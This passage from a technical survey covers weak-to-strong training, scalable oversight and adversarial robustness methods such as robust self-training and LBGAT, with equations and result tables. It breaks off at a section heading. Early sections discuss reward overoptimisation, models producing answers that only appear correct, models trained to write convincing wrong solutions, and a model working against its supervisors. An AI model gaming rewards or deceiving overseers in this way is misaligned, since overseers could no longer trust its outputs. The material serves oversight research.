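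*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled data for training smaller reward models, and language models were then trained to score highly on the smaller ones. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this kind of training nearly always raises the smaller model's score, but the gold model's score does not keep rising. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem but do not remove it.

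In weak-to-strong training the reward model is the larger one, which should help, but it is trained on worse labels. The 2022 experiments also left out a central problem, which is that human labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A model trained to score highly will tend to produce more of those answers.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This can happen when its scores for good and bad answers are so close that they provide only a weak training signal. For picking the best of several answers, however, a perfect ranking is always optimal.

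Burns and colleagues left reinforcement learning against a weak-to-strong reward model for future work. The closest test here is by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models on the easier three of five levels of competition mathematics, where the models learned to judge individual steps as well as final answers. They then optimised against these reward models on problems from all five levels:

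| Model and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on easy problems | 30.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on all problems | 31.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the easy-problem reward model | 34.0% |
| 34 billion parameters, fine-tuned on easy problems, majority vote over 256 answers | 46.0% |
| 34 billion parameters, 1,024 answers weighed by the easy-problem reward model | 52.5% |

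The reward models remained useful under this much pressure, and the smaller model did better than one fine-tuned on solutions to the hard problems. The experiment supports the idea that training on easy problems can carry over to hard ones. But because the labels for the easy problems were reliable, it doesn't show what happens when labels are flawed.

### Scalable oversight and trials with people

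Scalable oversight is meant to improve the supervision itself, whereas weak-to-strong training is meant to get more out of the supervision already available. In scalable oversight, a person might judge an answer with the help of an AI's criticisms, watch two AIs argue about it, or split a task into parts small enough to check. These methods mostly rely on work being easier to check than to do.

Research on scalable oversight raises the same question, because it also often uses weak models in place of people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests debate this way. Leike, one of the researchers behind the OpenAI experiments, calls the step from small models to people reasoning by analogy, not proof. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this directly by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

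Leike describes two OpenAI trials that involved people. In the first, one model learned to solve school mathematics problems correctly and another learned to write convincing wrong solutions. Both were trained to convince a small model, which learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they became faster and more accurate, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. When a model was instead trained only for correctness, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. This suggests a small model can usefully stand in for human judges, at least on easy problems with known answers. However, the solver was much less accurate than it could have been.

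In the second trial, people looked for errors in code with help from a model trained to point out bugs. They did better on average than people without it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The two approaches combine easily, and Ansh recommends treating them as one field. In one of Ansh's proposals, a person reads a model's criticisms of two answers, then compares the answers and states how confident they are. A strong reward model then trains only on the confident judgements. The OpenAI essay suggests having people judge some debates and training a strong model to extend their verdicts to new ones. It also proposes using weak-to-strong training only as a check. Developers would train a model with scalable oversight, then grade it with a separate reward model trained on human labels. They would not have to trust that the reward model had generalized correctly, because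 they would use a disagreement only as a reason to investigate.

The essay gives a rough guess at how a combination of methods might bridge a 10,000-fold gap in compute. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and another factor of 10 to 100 might come from checking work being easier than doing it. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

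Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training are less interchangeable if the model is working against its supervisors. A comment on Ansh's post predicts that some forms of scalable oversight will pass the adversarial evaluation but no weak-to-strong technique will. Better oversight can reveal more of what a model did, but weak-to-strong training still depends on how the model behaves where nobody can check.

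## How a student becomes robust when its supervisor is weaker

An image classifier that correctly labels 95% of clean photographs can still misclassify every one of them under attack. A student that learns only from a supervisor's answers on clean images may therefore become accurate without becoming robust. One way to address this is to take labels from a supervisor that isn't robust and use adversarial training to make the student robust. The other is to use a small robust model as the supervisor, with the aim of passing its robustness to a larger student.

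### Why a supervisor without robustness can be enough

Write $y(x)$ for the true class of a clean image $x$, $w(x)$ for the supervisor's label for that image, and $f(x')$ for the student's answer on an altered image $x'$ within the limit $\varepsilon$. An attack succeeds if some allowed $x'$ makes $f(x')$ differ from $y(x)$. When that happens, either the supervisor's label for the clean image was already wrong, or the label was right and the student's answer on $x'$ differs from it. The chance of a successful attack is at most the sum of the chances of these two events:

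$$P\big(\exists x': f(x') \ne y(x)\big) \;\le\; P\big(w(x) \ne y(x)\big) + P\big(\exists x': f(x') \ne w(x)\big)$$

The left side is the student's robust error. The right side contains the supervisor's clean error and the chance that some allowed change makes the student disagree with the supervisor's label for the clean image.

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 5% of clean images, and an attacker can make the student disagree with the supervisor's label on 40%. The student's robust error is then at most 45%. It reaches 45% if the student repeats the wrong label on every mislabelled image, whatever the attacker tries. The error is lower if the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes. If it gives the right answer on all the mislabelled images under every attack, they make up 5 of the 40 points of disagreement, and its robust error is 35%.

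This argument doesn't use the supervisor's answers on attacked images, so it holds even if the supervisor's robust accuracy is zero. The student becomes robust through adversarial training on the supervisor's labels, which directly lowers the second term of the bound.

The argument assumes that a small change never alters an image's true class, which is reasonable for photographs and the usual limit of 8/255. If an allowed change could alter the true class of 1% of images, a student that kept its answer would be wrong on those, and the bound would rise from 45% to 46%.

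Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used a close relative of this bound, with the student's own answer on the clean image in place of the supervisor's label:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + P\big(\exists x': f(x') \ne f(x)\big)$$

The last term measures the student's instability around an image and, like the second term of TRADES, needs no labels. It is usually the larger term. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was 87% accurate on clean images and 46% accurate under attack, so instability accounts for at least 41 of its 54 points of robust error. The same network resisted nearly every attack on its training images, but this stability did not carry over to new images, which suggests that training on more images would help, even if their labels are unreliable.

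### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with a method they called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without attacks.
2. Use it to label a large set of extra images.
3. Adversarially train a second classifier on both sets.

In the last step the loss is

$$\sum_{i} L_{\text{robust}}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{\text{robust}}\big(\tilde x_j, w(\tilde x_j)\big)$$

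where $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the TRADES loss, the $x_i$ are the labelled images, the $\tilde x_j$ are the extra ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra images count.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a filter with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 best matches for each of the ten, leaving out any image close to one in the test set. That gave 500,000 extra images on top of the original 50,000. The labeller and the student were both wide residual networks of the same design (WRN-28-10). At a limit of 8/255, the results against the strongest attack they tried on each model were:

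| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Self-training without attacks | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The experiment in the third row used the same extra images and ordinary training in both stages. The resulting network was the most accurate in the table but had no robustness, so the labels alone did not transfer any.

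The labeller was about 96% accurate on clean test images. By the argument above, its mistakes can account for at most 4 of the student's 37.5 points of robust error. On at least 33.5% of test images, the labeller was right and an attack still fooled the student, so better labels could not have helped much with those images.

An experiment on SVHN tested how much imperfect labels reduce the benefit of extra training data. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all with true labels. At a limit of 4/255, adversarial training on the core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.4% with their true labels and 86.0% with a classifier's labels, so the classifier's labels gave 96% of the gain.

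These accuracies hold only for the attacks that Carmon and colleagues tried, but the extra images also helped in a second version of the method, which gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain limit. This version trains on images with random noise instead of attacked ones, and classifies a new image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change within the limit would overturn it. At a limit of 2/255, the extra images raised the share of test images with a provably correct answer from 58.6% to 63.8%.

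In robust self-training, the first 100,000 extra images provided roughly half the benefit of all 500,000. The extra images still gave a noticeable gain when half of them were random ones from the web collection. Stronger data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the labelled images, added essentially nothing to robustness. With true labels for only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, robust self-training still beat ordinary adversarial training with all 50,000, although the filter that picked the extra images was itself trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images.

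### Why rough labels are good enough in theory

Carmon and colleagues also proved a result for a simple model with two classes. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ plus random noise, and the sign is the label. They learn a linear classifier by multiplying every image by its label and averaging the results. The noise tends to cancel, so the average approaches $\mu$.

A rough estimate of $\mu$ is enough for clean accuracy, but robustness requires a much better one because an attacker can exploit every weight, including those that are mostly leftover noise. If $n_0$ labelled images are enough for useful clean accuracy, useful robust accuracy takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many (ignoring constant and logarithmic factors). For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $d/n_0 = 1{,}000{,}000$, that is 0.04 × 1,000, or 40 times as many.

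The extra images don't need true labels. Suppose a classifier trained on the first $n_0$ images labels the rest and is right two thirds of the time. A correctly labelled image contributes $+\mu$ to the average and a wrongly labelled one $-\mu$, so the average comes to roughly $\tfrac23\mu - \tfrac13\mu = \tfrac13\mu$. This vector is shorter than $\mu$ but points the same way, and a linear classifier's output label depends only on the direction of its weights. With enough images, the noise in the average shrinks towards zero. Carmon and colleagues showed that this method needs only a constant factor more images than learning from true labels.

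Deep networks are not linear and their mistakes are not random, so the theorem only makes the experimental results plausible.

### How wrong the labels can be

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind independently combined two ways of learning from unlabelled images. One trains the student to give the supervisor's label under attack, as in robust self-training. The other uses the second term of the TRADES loss, which needs no labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, the combination reached 54.1% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Training on the 4,000 labelled images alone gave 32.5%, and training on all 36,000 with true labels gave 55.5%. The 32,000 extra images therefore improved robustness 94% as much without labels as with them.

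Cutting the supervisor's training set from 20,000 images to as few as 500 raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. The student's robust accuracy hardly changed as the supervisor's error rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, the student's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of a student trained without the extra images. The same kind of label errors hurt ordinary training far more, lowering clean accuracy by about 0.78 points for every extra point of label error.

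Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that the extra images mainly improve stability. If the supervisor labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the student learns something false about cats, but it also learns to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of that photograph, which is still useful. The bound allows robust error to rise by a full point for each point of label error, so it is much too pessimistic here.

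Their larger experiments, with extra images from the same web collection, are less impressive. The last column below is for MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn:

| Training | Extra images | Layers | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| Their method | 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
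| Their method | 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| Their method | 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| Their method | 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With 34 layers, the best result is five points above TRADES under the weaker attack but less than one point above it under the stronger one. Most of the improvement to 56.30% came from tripling the network's depth, though a network that size might not have been worth training on 50,000 images.

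Uesato and colleagues got worse results when they used 500,000 extra images, whereas Carmon and colleagues got better results with the same number. Uesato and colleagues attribute their result to images that don't belong to any of the ten classes. They had ranked candidate images by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier, which can't label an image "none of these". Carmon and colleagues' filter had an eleventh class for such images, which may explain the difference.

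All of these scores date from 2019, and the best entries on the public robustness leaderboard are now well above them. The division of labour has lasted, with the labeller needing only clean accuracy and the training procedure supplying the robustness. The labeller in robust self-training is "weak" only in its lack of robustness, since it is as large as its student and more accurate on clean images. Cui and colleagues' guide also learns only from clean images, but it is smaller than its target, and the two are trained at the same time.

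### The original model as a guide

The same arrangement works for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The best known, CLIP, turns images and captions into lists of numbers (features), and gives matching images and captions similar features. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". It can do this even for classes it has had no labelled examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images makes it more robust, but can damage the general knowledge that makes zero-shot classification possible.

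Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Zero-Shot Robustness of Vision Language Models Via Confidence-Aware Weighting*, used a frozen copy of the original CLIP as a guide. Their loss has three parts. The first is cross-entropy with the true labels on attacked images. The second is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x') \,\|\, w(x)\big)\,\big(1 - f_y(x')\big)$$

where $w(x)$ stands for the frozen model's probabilities on the clean image, $f(x')$ for the student's on the attacked one, and $f_y(x')$ for the probability that the student gives to the true class. If the student still gives the true class 90% under attack, the image gets a weight of 0.1. If an attack has lowered this to 20%, the weight is 0.8. The third part keeps the student's image features close to the frozen model's when both process the same attacked image.

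They fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet and tested on that dataset and 14 others, using AutoAttack with a limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR. The original CLIP had an average robust accuracy of 0.09%, and fine-tuning it on clean images raised this only to 0.26%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 29.08%, and their method raised it to 33.51%.

The guide made almost no difference on Tiny ImageNet, where adversarial fine-tuning alone scored 50.48% and the full method scored 50.52%. Average robust accuracy on the other 14 datasets rose from 27.6% to 32.3% with the full method. So adversarial fine-tuning made the student robust, and the frozen CLIP seems to have helped preserve its ability to classify images unlike those in its training set.

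### What a robust supervisor could add

A robust supervisor more often appears in adversarial distillation, where it is normally the larger model. Small networks are hard to make robust on their own, as Mądry and colleagues found. In a common form of the method, a large robust teacher trains first, and the student then learns to match, on attacked images, the probabilities that the teacher gives for clean ones:

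$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(w(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big)\Big]$$

*MMT-ARD* (2025) trains vision-language models by distilling from several teachers at once. On ViT-B-32, one of the smaller CLIP-type models, it raised robust accuracy by 4.32 points and zero-shot accuracy by 3.5 points, and it trained 2.3 times as efficiently as single-teacher methods.

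The formula also applies to a small teacher and a large student, but the reason to use a robust teacher is then less clear. Robust networks are less accurate on clean images, and if the teacher labels only clean images, the bound depends on the teacher only through its clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES had a clean error of 18.3%, compared with about 5% for an ordinary classifier. If an attacker can make the student disagree with the teacher's labels on 40% of images, the bound on the student's robust error is 45% with the ordinary teacher and 58.3% with the robust one.

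The student could instead copy the supervisor's answers on the attacked images themselves. If an attacked image $x'$ fools the student, then either the supervisor is also wrong about $x'$ or the two models disagree about it, which gives

$$\text{student's robust error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's robust error} + P\big(\exists x': f(x') \ne w(x')\big)$$

This bound does depend on the supervisor's robustness, but it starts from a higher error. The same ResNet-18 had a robust error of 49.4%, so the bound could not guarantee a lower robust error even for a student that copied it perfectly.

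These are only upper limits, and a robust supervisor might help in ways they don't account for. For example, its probabilities may show which classes an attacker can confuse, or they may be easier for a robust student to match than the very confident probabilities of an ordinary classifier.

A supervisor can also do much better on attacked images than its own robust error suggests, because that error is measured with attacks built against the supervisor, while training uses attacks built against the student. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports this for CLIP. An ordinary CLIP model has almost no robustness to attacks built against itself, but attacks built against a CLIP model with a different architecture do it less harm, even if neither model has had adversarial training. It can therefore give useful guidance on images that fool the student,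 and the paper uses this to make models more robust across 15 datasets.

### Robust SuperAlignment

In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small, weak vision-language model supervise a larger, stronger one without any true labels. They were motivated by the same worry about human supervision as Burns and colleagues. The usual weak-to-strong training passed on knowledge about clean images but typically not robustness. They attribute this to the lack of adversarial examples in the training, which fits the 0% that Carmon and colleagues measured for self-training without attacks.

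Their method therefore includes adversarial examples. This creates a further problem, because a weak model's guidance is unreliable. Dong and colleagues re-weight the alignment, so that the pull towards the supervisor varies, and refine the supervisor's guidance. These changes have a similar purpose to the confidence losses for clean data. Dong and colleagues also analyse when robustness can generalise from a weak model to a strong one, and they present the method as an add-on for large vision-language models.

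Some figures come from Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Text as Partial Constraint*, who used Robust SuperAlignment as a baseline for a method of their own. The comparison includes three other ways to fine-tune CLIP for robustness. TeCoA trains on attacked images with text labels, and PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original CLIP. FARE uses no labels and trains the model to keep the original CLIP's image features under attack. The attack is AutoAttack with a limit of 2/255:

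| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 14 datasets, clean | 14 datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.90% | 0.00% | 73.08% | 0.01% |
| TeCoA | 80.00% | 61.74% | 61.56% | 43.26% |
| PMG-AFT | 77.84% | 60.02% | 64.46% | 45.74% |
| FARE | 72.96% | 43.56% | 65.50% | 42.97% |
| Robust SuperAlignment | 75.84% | 58.30% | 68.75% | 48.38% |

Robust SuperAlignment is 3.4 points less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet but 5.1 points more robust on the other datasets, where it also keeps more clean accuracy. FARE is the fairer comparison because it doesn't use labels either, and Robust SuperAlignment beats it in every column. FARE's student still reached 43% robust accuracy, even though its supervisor, the original CLIP, has a robust accuracy of zero.

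There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Yu and colleagues credit Robust SuperAlignment to a different group, citing the paper that introduced FARE. Their own method scores highest, with 64.05% robust accuracy on ImageNet, but the training loss they give for it contains no attacked images. That score is hard to reconcile with the near-zero robustness that other researchers found after training on clean images alone.

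The comparison also leaves out the weak supervisor's own score and the result of the same training with a non-robust supervisor, so it doesn't show how much of the 58.30% came from the supervisor's robustness and how much from training on attacked images.

### Robustness, fairness and privacy in language models

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked a similar question about small language models. The supervisor had 14 million parameters and the student 410 million. Both came from Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size. The researchers looked at four properties:

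- Adversarial robustness is accuracy on sentences that someone has altered to mislead a model, in six language tasks.
- Robustness to unfamiliar text is accuracy on film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- Fairness is how similar the rates are at which the model predicts a high income for men and for women, based on census records.
- Privacy is how rarely the model completes passages from its training emails word for word.

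Each property has its own addition to the training loss. For adversarial robustness, the loss is a weighted average over clean and altered sentences:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared training with no such addition, with the addition for the supervisor only, and with the addition for both models. They counted a property as generalising from weak to strong if the student did better than its supervisor, and a strong model trained on true labels did better still:

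| Addition to the loss | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | no | yes | yes | no |
| Supervisor only | no | yes | no | no |
| Both models | yes | yes | yes | no |

The "yes" for adversarial robustness in the top row is surprising given the image results. One likely reason for it is that the altered sentences came from a ready-made dataset, whereas PGD and AutoAttack build new attacks against the model under test. The supervisor was right on 71% of the altered sentences without any special training. A larger model is generally better at language tasks, so it can beat its supervisor on a fixed set of harder sentences without inheriting any robustness.

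When only the supervisor trained on altered sentences, its robust accuracy rose to 78%. The student also became more robust but did not overtake the supervisor. The student's own loss had not changed, so some robustness apparently passed to it through the supervisor's labels. This result is therefore better evidence of transfer than the "yes" above it in the table, even though it counts as a "no".

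When both models also trained on altered sentences, the student was significantly more robust than its supervisor, and the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues increased its lead. But none of the three set-ups adds altered sentences to the student's training alone. A student that trains on them with labels from an ordinary supervisor might do just as well, as Carmon and colleagues' student did with images.

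The result also depended on the supervisor. With a larger supervisor of 70 million parameters, students of 410 million and one billion parameters no longer showed the expected gain in adversarial robustness over their supervisor, even with the addition for both models. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the strong model may be able to learn robustness without help, or that the size of the gap between the models matters. Fairness and robustness to unfamiliar text still generalised with the larger supervisor.

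In every set-up, the student was less private than its supervisor. Without any addition to the loss, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the text that the researchers tried to extract, and the student 45%. Privacy training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the weight updates, lowered the supervisor's rate to 14% but the student's only to 44%. The supervisor's privacy training protects only the emails that the supervisor trained on, while the student learns from a different set and, being larger, memorises more of it. When the student also had privacy training, its rate fell to 26%, still almost twice its supervisor's.

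## Learnable boundary guided adversarial training: a small clean model guides a large robust one

Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) trains the guide and target together. The target learns from all of the guide's logits, whereas the student in robust self-training learns only from the labeller's predicted labels. Cui and colleagues released LBGAT in November 2020, three years before Burns and colleagues published their work on weak-to-strong generalisation, and did not present the guide as weak. They wanted to keep more of the clean accuracy that is usually lost in adversarial training, and found that the guide also made the target more robust.

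### A fixed guide

The simpler version of the method, BGAT, uses a guide that doesn't change:

1. Train the guide on clean images with their true labels, then freeze it.
2. For each batch, alter the images with PGD to fool the target.
3. Train the target so that its logits on each attacked image match the guide's logits on the original.

Write $f$ for the target's logits, $g$ for the guide's, $\theta$ for the target's weights, $x$ for a clean image and $x'$ for its attacked version. The loss is

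$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x'),\, g(x)\big)\big]$$

The only change from plain adversarial training is that the target model trains towards the guide's logits instead of the true label.

This loss trains the target only on attacked images, but Cui and colleagues argue that the target should also classify clean ones well. PGD searches for the altered image with the highest loss, so the original normally has a lower one. If the target learns to classify the attacked image correctly, it should therefore classify the original correctly too. This is plausible, but it applies equally to plain adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.80% to 86.82% in their experiments. Any advantage of BGAT must therefore come from the guide's logits.

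### Training the two together

The best logits for clean images may not be the best ones for a robust model to copy. In LBGAT, the guide and target both start from random weights, and the guide can adjust to the target as they learn:

$$\min_{\theta,\, \theta_g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x'),\, g(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta_g$ stands for the guide's weights, and $\beta$ is 1 in all the experiments. The second term trains the guide on true labels. Without it, the two models could bring the loss to zero by giving the same constant logits for every image.

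Cui and colleagues compared both versions with plain adversarial training, using WRN-34-10 as the target:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.82% | 60.90% | 52.87% | 27.46% |
| BGAT | 89.00% | 67.72% | 55.40% | 30.20% |
| LBGAT | 87.08% | 66.29% | 56.60% | 34.30% |

The fixed guide gives higher clean accuracy and the learnable one gives higher robustness. But BGAT's fixed guide was an ensemble of two large networks, a WideResNet and an Inception-ResNet, while LBGAT's learnable guide was a single ResNet-18, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from letting the guide learn.

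Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *AdaGAT*. They trained a guide and target together, with and without letting the squared error change the guide. The target became more robust when the guide could adjust, even though the guide's clean accuracy was lower. This supports the idea that the most accurate guide isn't necessarily the most useful.

### One training step

For each batch of 128 images, LBGAT does the following:

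1. Alter the images with ten PGD steps of size 0.007 against the current target, up to the usual limit of 0.031.
2. Run the clean images through the guide and the attacked ones through the target.
3. Compute the guide's cross-entropy with the true labels, and the squared error between the two sets of logits.
4. Update the guide's weights using both terms.
5. Update the target's weights using the squared error only, since the target's weights don't appear in the cross-entropy term.

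For example, the guide might give a clean photograph of a cat the logits (2, 1, −1) for cat, dog and truck. The target might give the attacked version (1, 1.5, −0.5), misclassifying it as a dog. The mean squared error between the two sets of logits is then 0.5, and the guide's cross-entropy on the clean photograph is 0.349.

Real training changes weights, which move the logits indirectly. To see which way each term pushes, suppose that gradient descent could move the logits themselves, with a step size of 0.6:

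| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target, before** | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Change from squared error | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Target, after** | 1.40 | 1.30 | −0.70 |
| **Guide, before** | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Change from squared error | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Change from cross-entropy | +0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| **Guide, after** | 1.78 | 1.04 | −0.82 |

After the step, the target predicts "cat". The guide still does too, but its probability for "cat" has fallen from 0.71 to 0.64 because the squared error pulls the two models towards each other with equal force. The cross-entropy offsets part of this fall. The squared error has dropped from 0.5 to 0.07.

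The true label "cat" never enters the target's loss. If the guide had mistaken the photograph for a dog, the squared error would have pulled the target towards "dog" too. The label still affects the target indirectly, through the guide and through the attack, because PGD uses the label to find changes that raise the loss.

The guide is no longer needed after training, so the finished classifier runs at its usual speed. The guide also adds little to the training time. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports 848 seconds per pass through the data with LBGAT and 821 without it, an increase of 3%. Building the attacks takes most of the time because it requires ten forward and backward passes through the large target, while the small guide needs only one, on the clean images.

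### The setting α

Cui and colleagues also combined LBGAT with TRADES. They replaced its clean-accuracy term with the LBGAT loss and kept its stability term, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x'), g(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x') \,\|\, f(x)\big)$$

The KL term compares the probabilities computed from the logits. The weight $\alpha$ corresponds to the $\beta$ in TRADES, which is different from the $\beta$ that weights the guide's cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues set the TRADES $\beta$ to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. Cui and colleagues report LBGAT results with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 6$.

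At $\alpha = 6$ the stability term can easily outweigh the guidance. If the target's logits on the clean cat photograph were also (2, 1, −1), the KL divergence would be 0.272, so the stability term would add 1.63 to the loss, while the squared error would add 0.5.

At $\alpha = 0$ the term vanishes, and the method should be identical to plain LBGAT. But the reported results differ:

| Dataset | Plain LBGAT, clean / PGD-20 | LBGAT with TRADES, $\alpha = 0$, clean / PGD-20 |
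|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.08% / 56.60% | 88.22% / 57.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.29% / 34.30% | 70.03% / 33.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.50% / 14.00% | 47.80% / 14.31% |

The likely reason is the attack used during training. Plain LBGAT's attack uses the true label, while the attack in TRADES raises the stability term, which needs no label. If the $\alpha = 0$ version uses the TRADES attack, true labels reach its target only through the guide. The choice of attack seems to matter a lot on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy differs by 11 points.

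The released models carry the names LBGAT0 and LBGAT6, after the value of $\alpha$, and later papers compare against either one.

### Results against TRADES

In the main experiments, a ResNet-18 guided a WRN-34-10. Cui and colleagues used TRADES on the same large network as their baseline, and tested Tiny ImageNet only with PGD:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
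| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT, $\alpha = 0$ | 88.22% | 57.55% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT, $\alpha = 6$ | 81.98% | 57.78% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 62.37% | 25.31% | 22.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 56.50% | 30.93% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT, $\alpha = 0$ | 70.03% | 33.01% | 27.05% |
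| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT, $\alpha = 6$ | 60.43% | 35.50% | 29.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 38.51% | 13.48% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | LBGAT, $\alpha = 0$ | 47.80% | 14.31% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | LBGAT, $\alpha = 6$ | 39.26% | 16.42% | – |

With $\alpha = 0$, nearly all of the benefit is in clean accuracy. Compared with TRADES at its more robust setting, LBGAT gains 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 13.5 on CIFAR-100 and 9.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Its robustness advantage shrinks to 0.22 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

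On CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ and LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ have similar clean accuracy. TRADES is 0.4 points higher, but it is 4.8 points less robust under AutoAttack. So LBGAT offers a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, as Cui and colleagues intended.

With $\alpha = 6$, LBGAT beats TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.5 points under AutoAttack and by 3.9 points on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it gains only half a point of robustness and loses almost three points of clean accuracy.

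PGD-20 overstates LBGAT's advantage. On CIFAR-100, TRADES's accuracy is 4.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while LBGAT's is 6.0 or 6.2 points lower, depending on $\alpha$. The Tiny ImageNet gains would therefore probably be smaller under AutoAttack too.

Cui and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds the altered images against a different model. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ classified 68.35% of images correctly when the attacks came from an ordinary network, and TRADES with $\beta = 6$ classified 55.52%. This gap of 12.8 points mostly reflects a difference of 13.5 points before any attack, since the attack lowers each model's accuracy by less than two points. The test is more useful as a check on the white-box figures. Some defences only hide their gradients, and attacks built against another model can then do more damage than attacks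 on the model itself. LBGAT did not have this problem in this test, as even attacks built against a robust TRADES model left it with 50.27% accuracy, well above its 33.01% under white-box PGD.

A wider target network, WRN-34-20, reached 30.20% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 6$. In November 2020 this was the best published result without extra training images, just ahead of a much larger network at 30.03%. The evidence for a robustness gain was weaker on CIFAR-10 from the start. With the same wider network, LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ had 53.58% robust accuracy, compared with 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' plain adversarial training with early stopping, though its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher.

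LBGAT can also improve on stronger baselines than TRADES. On CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation had 60.38% clean accuracy and 28.86% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In a later update to their code, Cui and colleagues report 62.31% and 30.44% for the two methods combined, and 62.99% and 31.20% for a further version.

### Why the guide might help

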